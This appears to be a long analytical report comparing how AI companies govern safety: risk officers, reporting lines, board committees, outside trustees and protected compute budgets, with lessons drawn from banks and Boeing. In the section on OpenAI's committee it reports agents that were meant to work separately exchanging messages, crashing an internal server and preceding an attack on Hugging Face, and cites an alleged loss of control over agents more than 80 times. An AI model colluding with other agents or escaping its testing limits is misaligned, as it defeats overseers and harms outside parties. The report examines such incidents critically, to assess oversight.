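Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to an executive risk officer. Version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, commits it to keeping the post. The officer proposes changes to the policy, settles how to interpret it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and handles reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on risk reports and the release plans that follow from them. The Future of Life Institute's summary of version 3.2 attributed that power to the chief executive alone, so the officer's position is stronger than the summary suggested. However, the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

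Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to any of several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is sensible, because otherwise an officer accused of ignoring the policy could end up investigating the complaint.

Staff can use the safeguard to take a complaint about the officer to the board, but it does not give the officer a private route to the board when the complaint is about the chief executive. Anthropic promises the directors quarterly updates on reported breaches, in addition to the approved risk reports. The policy's governance section describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". It does not give the officer a right to meet directors alone, or specify who appoints, pays, appraises or dismisses the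 officer.

In practice, the officer has been a senior executive with another job. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. Both would have failed Basel's rule against dual hatting. A co-founder is probably harder to push aside than a hired risk manager, and other executives are more likely to listen. But a chief science officer helps to build the models, and a founder's shares become more valuable if the models sell. Outsiders can only guess whether the officer's authority or these conflicts of interest matter more in a close decision.

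Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk has a clearer but weaker reporting line. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases, so a director who wants to challenge a launch must challenge their own boss. Under Meta's framework, staff can report breaches anonymously to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer or the director, but the Future of Life Institute's summary lists no board member among the recipients. The board oversees compliance in general terms, so its members may still hear of a serious dispute, but the framework doesn't give the director a way to ensure that they hear of it.

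OpenAI has had two posts that partly resemble an executive risk officer. The head of safety systems runs a large part of its safety work, and the head of preparedness has led the group that tests models for catastrophic dangers. Neither post gives its holder sole charge of risk across the company, and both sit some way below the chief executive. Saachi Jain currently leads safety systems under Amelia Glaese. Jain's findings can reach the leadership through the Safety Advisory Group as well as through her manager, but she would still depend on her managers for her pay and prospects.

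Google DeepMind names no executive risk officer in its framework. An earlier version gave its AGI Safety Council the job of periodically reviewing how the company carried out the framework. In 2025, Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led that council. Legg has the standing to challenge other executives, but he led the council alongside a senior research job rather than having risk as his main duty. The framework also makes no one person responsible for the result.

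xAI does not name an officer either. Its framework refers to "risk owners", people responsible for heading off particular risks. Such people are useful, but they usually manage a risk themselves, while an executive risk officer checks whether other people have managed theirs. Google and xAI have both agreed to the EU code's safety chapter, so each may have designated a senior manager without naming that person publicly. An outsider cannot give much credit for a post whose holder, rank and boss are all unknown.

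### Reorganisations without a change of rules

A company can move its safety staff under a different manager without editing its safety framework. OpenAI has done this repeatedly since 2024, so a scorecard's description of a reporting line can quickly go out of date.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever also sat on the board until November 2023, which gave alignment research an unusually direct line to the directors, but one that depended on him personally and ended when he left the board. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that both men resigned in May 2024, within hours of each other. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across the company, but did not change the Preparedness Framework it had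 adopted five months earlier.

The preparedness team also changed leaders several times. Aleksander Madry led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to other research. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down in 2025. Altman advertised the job that December and announced in February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic to fill it. That month, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose former leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". According to Gizmodo, Achiam left in July, a few days before news that the head of safety systems was also leaving.

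That head was Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. He left when the July merger put the safety teams under Glaese, whose role was new. OpenAI made Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent replacement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

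The change soon made the Future of Life Institute's evidence out of date. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and listed Heidecke as the leader of safety systems and Glaese as the leader of alignment. By the second week of July, Heidecke was leaving and Glaese was in charge of both areas. The Preparedness Framework did not have to change, because it describes what the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership do with safety findings, not who manages the people producing them.

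The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Its spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the division of work is not in dispute, and that no single team now sees all the catastrophic risks together.

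If she is right, Jain may be the most junior person whose job is to combine these findings. That makes her own independence more important. In its statement, OpenAI called her the head of safety without the word "interim", but did not say whether the post was permanent or who could remove her.

Merging safety with research is not necessarily a loss. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives the main argument for it, which is that a separate safety team may see a model only after developers have made most of the important decisions. Researchers who work alongside the developers can catch problems sooner. The argument against is that a separate team can push back when the safest choice conflicts with a launch, and may lose that ability once both groups share a boss. Glaese had led alignment work before her promotion, and in August she publicly defended keeping research on hold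 until it met tougher security standards. A sympathetic manager can make a weak reporting line work well, but a successor may not.

Turnover is also ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports two more departures that summer: Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. None of these exits shows by itself that OpenAI punished someone for raising concerns. But three people have led safety systems since 2024, and frequent changes can reduce real authority even if every departure was friendly, because a new or interim head has had less time to build the alliances needed to uphold a refusal.

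Google made a similar change in April 2024, when chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that its Responsible AI teams would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds its models. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework the following month. The current version does not name the body that approves releases, so Google could reorganise its safety staff again without having to correct the document.

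Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, so executives cannot properly abolish the Responsible Scaling Officer on their own. They seem free to change the officer's boss, though, because the policy does not specify one. A company could instead state in its framework who the head of safety reports to, require board approval to change that, and promise to announce any change. Raters could then check for an announcement instead of relying on leaked memos.

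### What happened when banks appointed risk officers

AI companies are too few and too new for a statistical test of whether these arrangements reduce risk. Banks are the best available substitute, because many appointed chief risk officers before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and researchers could compare how the banks fared. The results are better evidence for strong risk officers than for risk officers in general.

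In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on a risk management index. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if the officer was an executive and among its best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The index also included how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. It therefore measures something close to stature, with pay as a sign of how much the company valued the officer.

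Their main outcome was tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. They measured it by how badly a company's shares did on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The study follows the same banks over time, so it can compare each bank with its own past, which removes most of the effect of long-standing differences in caution between banks. It cannot rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious during the study. For example, a new board might promote the risk officer and sell off risky loans in the same year, and the index would then appear to explain a change that the board had made. The index also combines several features, so the study does not isolate the effect of the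 reporting line.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied this reporting line directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They compared share returns and return on equity, a measure of profit, at more than 300 US banks during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did significantly better, mostly by losing less, than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, did not predict better results and were sometimes associated with worse ones.

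This result is the most relevant one for rating reporting lines, but it is weaker evidence of causation than the study by Ellul and Yerramilli because it comes from comparing different banks during one crisis. A bank whose risk officer reports directly to the board may also have had careful directors who would have avoided bad mortgages anyway. The result also measures what happened to shareholders, whose interests differ from the public's.

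In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large US banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more new and risky derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The study followed well over 100 banks from the 1990s until after the 2008 financial crisis.

Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of the new officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, and the derivatives seemed to offer that. The appointment may also have made other managers less careful, because they assumed risk was now someone else's responsibility. Psychologists have described a related effect called moral licensing, in which people who have done something virtuous feel freer to behave badly afterwards.

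The order of events provides stronger evidence than a simple comparison of banks with and without officers, but it does not establish the cause. A bank planning to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire someone who understood them. The plan would then have led to the appointment, and the officer might even have kept the holdings smaller than they would otherwise have been.

The three studies are compatible if a risk officer's effect depends on the officer's power. Pernell and colleagues examine what followed the appointment of an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measure how powerful the officer was. An officer with a title but little influence might reassure people without restraining anyone, whereas one with high pay and rank might reduce the bank's risks. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits the finding of Aebi, Sabato and Schmid that reporting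 to the board made a difference.

The numbers themselves do not apply to AI developers. A bank can measure many of its risks every day and reduce them gradually by selling some of its loans, while an AI company may face a single decision about one model. Chief risk officers at banks also have established methods and a government supervisor who can ask why the bank ignored their advice. Most importantly, a bank's shareholders bear a large part of its losses, which gives executives a selfish reason to listen to the risk officer. If an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic, nearly all of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

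The moral licensing explanation may apply better to AI companies, because it depends on how managers behave and not on anything specific to loans. If it does, a scorecard that awards points just for having an executive risk officer might encourage companies to appoint one with little effect, or even make matters worse. A direct reporting line to the board has more support as an indicator, although the directors must also be able to act on what the officer tells them.

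## Board safety committees and outside trustees

A risk officer who can warn the board needs directors who understand the warning and can act on it. Most boards spend much of their time on finance, pay and legal trouble, so a board that takes safety seriously usually assigns it to a committee of a few directors. That committee may closely supervise the chief executive, or it may have little effect beyond a mention in the company's annual report.

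A rater can tell the difference by asking five questions:

- Are the members independent of management and of anyone who profits from a launch?
- Does at least one of them know enough about the technology to question a test result?
- Does the committee have its own staff, or money to hire advisers?
- Does it receive the safety evidence before a release?
- Can it reverse management's decision?

US law imposes similar standards on audit committees, the directors who oversee a listed company's accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every member to be independent. It also let the committee hire lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and made companies disclose whether any member was a financial expert. No law sets comparable requirements for a committee that oversees AI safety.

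OpenAI's earlier board shows why raters should ask separately about a board's information and its power. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. According to Courthouse News, she said the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed". Yet they could hire, assess and dismiss the chief executive, which is about as much formal power as a board can have. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the directors lacked the support to keep him out. Altman returned within a week, and McCauley lost her seat.

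The table applies the test to four companies, as far as public evidence allows.

| Body | Independent members | Technical knowledge | Own staff | Evidence before release | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partly | Yes | None known | Yes, but extent unclear | Can withhold approval or order a halt |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Depends on who is serving | Not disclosed | Usually learns afterwards | Must approve in one special case |
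| Meta's board | Partly | Unclear | Not disclosed | No clear commitment | None in Meta's framework |
| Google DeepMind | No named committee | – | – | – | – |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, led it with two other directors and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. The committee was suited to its first task, a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety procedures, but it could hardly supervise Altman while he was a member.

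Altman and the employees left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on major models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

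The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes a slightly different role for the directors, who can "reverse a decision" by OpenAI's leadership. To stop a release, they must therefore learn of the decision and act in time.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, protect charitable assets, so they could have challenged the change. The Delaware Attorney General (2025), Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object if OpenAI kept several promises. Her first concern was that the company's financial interests should not dilute its safety mission.

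The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms in detail, and Delaware's are very similar. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

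These terms are much stronger than a power to reverse decisions afterwards. If the committee must approve a release, the release should not go ahead when the committee hasn't responded. Because the committee can halt a model that has passed every required test, it could act on a danger that the tests did not cover. On paper, it has a broad veto over deployment, which OpenAI's safety staff lack.

The memorandum also gives the chair good access to information. The chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings, and must receive everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety. The memorandum gives the other members no equivalent right. Those who also sit on the board will get much of the same information, but they are less independent of the company.

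The main weakness in the committee's independence is the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. In September 2026, the advocacy project Not For Private Gain (2026) found that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. It complained that most directors had business ties that could affect their judgment, such as running a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. D'Angelo's Quora, for example, has an app that sells access to OpenAI's models. Kolter also has an outside interest as a co-founder of Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security flaws and might want AI developers as customers.

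To address the overlap between the boards, the attorneys general required directors who serve on both to take annual training on their separate duties. However, the company's own chief compliance officer gives the training along with outside lawyers. More usefully, the attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that a second director, besides the committee's chair, served only on the nonprofit's board.

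OpenAI probably met that requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano will attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI systems from human feedback and later founded a research group on keeping AI under human control. He and Kolter give the committee more technical knowledge than most boards have.

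Christiano also seems unlikely to be a docile member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that the figures were subjective. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His willingness to publish this is encouraging, though he has only one vote on the committee.

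Staffing is harder to assess. The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

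The project is by people who work for groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, and a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the committee has no staff. If it has none, Kolter and his colleagues would have to rely on the company to select and explain the evidence about its own models, and they would have to review it in whatever time their other jobs allow. They could ask better questions than most directors but would struggle to check the company's answers.

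### Two requested delays and a breach

When the attorneys general announced their terms, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

In May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

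Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee does more than receive briefings. It suggests that the committee sees models before release and that the company waits for its answers. But Kolter did not name the models or explain the concerns, so it is unclear whether the committee postponed a major launch or asked for another week of tests on a minor one. The absence of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. The committee is not publicly known to have reversed a decision by OpenAI's leadership.

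The events of July to September 2026 did not produce one either. As Not For Private Gain recounts, OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

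The committee could arguably have stopped those tests. Its responsibilities cover the development of models as well as their release, and its approval right extends to company actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions need approval. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, which is a proper role but one that began after the damage was done.

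The committee's role in September's release decisions is also unclear. TechCrunch reported, in an article that the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried in translation, that the committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra. If so, it presumably approved Astra at the start of the month, but it has not published its reasons. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved later in September, and no report attributes that decision to the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the security incidents when TechCrunch asked OpenAI for his views, and the company did not reply.

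In November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI developer had found.

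Many of those 80 incidents may have been minor or come to light only after the attack. But if the committee heard about the serious ones beforehand, it did not stop the testing in time. If nobody told it, it lacked information when it most needed it. OpenAI could largely resolve this question by publishing when the committee received each warning and what it did next.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

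The outside trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, are further removed from the company than OpenAI's committee and have less direct power over releases. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, increasing over time to a majority. They have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five trustees, but the trustees elect their own successors.

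The Trust has a strong form of independence because the chief executive cannot fill it with friends. Its technical knowledge is less certain, since the first trustees came mostly from charities and public policy. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

The trustees' main power, electing a majority of Anthropic's board, works slowly. Directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores safety, so this power would give the trustees great influence over the company's behavior across several years, but it is a poor way to stop a release planned for next week. Its effect also depends on whom the trustees elect. Their choices have included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who know how to run technology companies but are not safety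 specialists.

Because Anthropic's trustees usually receive a risk report only after executives have approved it, they can ask questions or consider whether the board needs different members, but they have no clear right to stop the release.

The exception is that the Trust and the board must both approve going ahead when a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in the decision. This is a sensible place for an outside check, because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe the argument that "our rivals are doing it anyway." The weakness is that someone has to judge how large a part the comparison played, and if the executives who prepare the report do this, they could avoid the requirement by attributing the decision mainly to their safeguards. There is no publicly known case of the trustees refusing approval.

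Anthropic explained in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless because Anthropic had not disclosed how large that majority had to be. His conclusion was too strong, since a high threshold would make such a change difficult. But he was right that the threshold matters, especially as investors put in more money and have more to lose from a cautious board.

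### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's framework gives its board only general oversight. The directors could still intervene in a release, as any board can, but executives don't have to wait for them. Mark Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive and controls most of the shareholders' votes, so a director who opposed him on a major release would still need his support to be re-elected.

Meta has accepted a stronger arrangement for privacy. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company, then called Facebook, to create a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. These rules were meant to reduce Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions. They show that a company with a controlling founder can protect directors who may disagree with him, though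 they don't guarantee good oversight. Meta could adopt similar rules for AI safety.

Google DeepMind's safety framework names no board committee. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors are ultimately responsible for it but also oversee Google's search and advertising businesses and a fleet of driverless cars. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google and Meta have since signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for a board committee, so raters may soon be able to apply the test to committees at both companies.

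### Boeing's committee and the door plug

The experience of the aircraft manufacturer Boeing suggests that a board safety committee is not enough on its own. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In August 2019, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, chaired by the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, to oversee the safe design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's products. Boeing also set up a new safety organisation that would report to both the committee and senior management.

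The committee filled a gap in the board's oversight of safety. Shareholders sued the directors over the crashes, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main part of the case to proceed. She found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that, before the crashes, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and management was not required to report to the directors about it regularly. The directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

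On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 about 16,000 feet above Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for repairs and closed it without reinstalling four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the work. It also found that Boeing's procedure for removing parts had a history of compliance problems going back at least ten years.

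A federal expert panel published a report on Boeing's safety culture the following month. Congress had ordered the review after the two crashes, and the panel had started work in 2023, so it was not investigating the door plug. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. It also found that some employees who assessed aircraft on behalf of the government could still face retaliation from managers, for example over pay.

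Boeing's committee would do fairly well on much of the five-question test. Most of the board was independent, and in 2021 it gained David Joyce, who had run General Electric's jet engine business. The directors had ample authority to order changes in the factories. The likely weak point was information, because if factory workers and senior managers had such different views of safety, directors who heard mainly from management could easily have been misled.

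The Boeing case shows that a company can have a board safety committee for more than four years and still make a basic and dangerous mistake. It does not show that the committee was useless, because nobody knows how many defects Boeing would have missed without it, and one accident is too little evidence to compare the periods before and after 2019. No director could have noticed four missing bolts on one aircraft, and the committee inherited habits that had developed over decades in a company with well over 100,000 employees.

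However, Boeing already had evidence that staff kept having trouble with the procedure for removing parts, so a committee could have asked why. This is the closest parallel with OpenAI, where staff had seen some of the warning signs two months before the attack on Hugging Face. At both companies, directors could act only on warnings that reached them. A rater should therefore give limited credit for a committee's formal powers until the company can show that bad news reaches the committee early, including from people other than the executives it supervises.

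## Protected budgets and computing power

A board committee cannot learn of a danger that nobody had the computing power to test for. AI developers train, study and run their models on large clusters of specialised chips, and they rarely have enough for all three. Researchers testing a model for dangerous abilities therefore compete for chips with the teams training the next model and serving customers.

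A protected budget limits who can take money or computing power away from the safety team. If the head of product can move the team's chips to a launch without anyone else's approval, the head of product in effect decides how much testing the company does. Even a large, well-paid team with a veto would then lack the evidence to defend using it. A rater therefore needs to find out who can take the team's resources away, however large those resources are.

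### Four meanings of a safety budget

When a company describes what it devotes to safety, it may mean an amount spent, a promised share, a reserved allocation or a right to draw on more.

A company's past spending on safety doesn't commit it to future spending. OpenAI, for instance, announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. OpenAI's managers can't easily take the money back once they have paid it, but it goes to researchers outside the company and doesn't require OpenAI to spend anything the following year.

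A promised share is a percentage of some total that a company says it will devote to safety. Even a large percentage can give safety work little support, depending on what the total is, how long the company has to deliver, and who calculates the share.

A reserved allocation is a specific quantity of money, staff positions or chips that a team controls now and that other managers cannot use without the team's consent. Only a reserved allocation fully meets the definition of a protected budget.

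A right to draw lets a team get more money or computing power when it needs it, such as when a test turns up an unexpected result a week before launch. The right is stronger if executives must grant the request than if they can refuse it. On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit has a strong right to draw because its own board settles disputes over what the company must supply, but that right serves the directors who oversee the company rather than the researchers who test its models.

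Protecting a safety team's computing power can matter more than how much it has. Suppose two companies each need 1,200 chip-weeks to test a new model, where a chip-week is one chip running for a week. The model is ready for testing four weeks before launch. Company A's safety team normally has 1,000 chips, but managers can take them for other work, and they take 80% before the launch. The remaining 200 chips provide 800 chip-weeks, enough for two-thirds of the tests. Company B's safety team has only 400 chips, but managers can't take them. It has 1,600 chip-weeks available, so it finishes the tests in three weeks and has a week left to investigate any odd results.

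Company A's team still gets more than twice as much computing power over a year with one such rush, 48,800 chip-weeks against 20,800. Company A may well be the better place to work for long-term research. Protection is most valuable for work that cannot wait, most clearly tests before a release. The result also depends on how much the managers take. If they took only half of Company A's chips, its team would finish testing sooner than Company B's.

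### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety on July 5, 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years, the time it had given itself to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

The words "secured to date" meant that the 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, for example, the full 20% would come to 2% of the new total. This limit was easy to miss, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

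The announcement was also unclear about who would get the computing power. Its subtitle tied the computing power to the new team, but further down OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected "many teams to contribute".

OpenAI's 2023 announcement stated how much computing power it would commit, for how long and for what purpose, which is more than most companies offer. But OpenAI did not explain how it would measure the 20%, when it would report on progress, or what would stop managers from using the chips for something else. The announcement therefore deserved some credit for promising a share of computing power, but a rater should not have counted that share as a protected budget.

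For the next ten months, outsiders had little evidence either way. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a paper does not show how many chips the team requested and did not get.

The first public sign of trouble came in May 2024, when both leaders of the team resigned. Jan Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four days later, the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, based on accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

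According to these sources, the team got its computing power from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra capacity, called "flex" compute internally. Executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team therefore had no reserved allocation and no guarantee of getting more when it asked.

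The promise was vague even to the people it was meant to help. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Without a schedule, a team has little basis for complaining about a shortfall in any given quarter.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence in the company. They thought he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. If they are right, the team's resources depended on his standing in the company. But another source said the problems had been there from the start, which would mean that even a co-founder with a seat on the board could not get the company to honour a public promise. A rule that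 reserved chips for the team would have helped in either case.

These accounts are anonymous because the sources feared for their jobs or shares. Disappointed researchers may also remember their treatment as worse than it was. However, Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment.

By the time these accounts appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, so the promised computing power had no obvious recipient. A better-written commitment would have specified who would receive it if the team closed.

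### What OpenAI told the senators

Two months later, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it still planned to honor its pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if so, what steps it would take (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), but it apparently gave no figure for what it had delivered. In the letter, the company added that it had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this the next day, promising "at least 20%" to "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

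OpenAI was partly right, since the 2023 announcement did expect other teams to contribute, but it interpreted the promise too broadly. The announcement distinguished research on superintelligence from OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe, and said the new team's work would be in addition to it. If any safety work counts towards the 20%, the company can meet the target partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

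By the end of August 2024, a rater would also have known that many of the researchers had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had revealed the Bing test, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half the staff who worked on long-term risks had left within several months. This was only one person's estimate, but reserved chips are of little use to a team that cannot replace its researchers, so a protected budget should also cover staff positions.

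OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver the 20% on the most generous reading of its promise. It may already have done so, especially if all safety work counts, because a fifth of its 2023 computing power is probably a small part of what it uses today. But this would not have helped the researchers who needed the chips in 2023 and 2024, when executives were refusing their requests. A rater who wants to credit a promised share should ask for a delivery schedule and a yearly figure, and lower the grade if the company provides neither.

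### Promises of "sufficient" resources

Companies' safety frameworks tend to describe resources without giving amounts. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer has been responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk human, financial and computing resources in its framework. The European Union's code of practice contains a similar general expectation.

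It is unclear what would breach either promise. Anthropic would clearly break its own if the officer reported that the safety team could not carry out the policy and executives did nothing. But if the officer thinks the resources are sufficient, nobody outside the company has a standard for disagreeing. The officer also has a duty to oversee the allocation, but that does not by itself give the officer the power to take chips from another team. An officer who asked for more resources and was refused could end up responsible for a shortage that someone else caused.

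Meta's wording is more specific about the kinds of resources and less specific about the amount. A director with twenty researchers and no chips could fairly say that Meta had broken its promise, but probably could not if the team had a handful of chips. Under either wording, only an extreme shortage would count as a breach, so a company could halve its safety team's computing power before a launch without clearly breaking its promise.

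Vague wording has a legitimate purpose, because the computing power needed for safety tests changes with each model and a fixed number could soon be too low. Companies could instead define resources as insufficient if the safety team did not finish the tests its framework requires, or finished them only by dropping checks it had planned. The framework could also forbid managers from reducing the team's chips between the start of testing and the release unless the risk officer agrees in writing. Directors or an outside auditor could check compliance with both rules from records.

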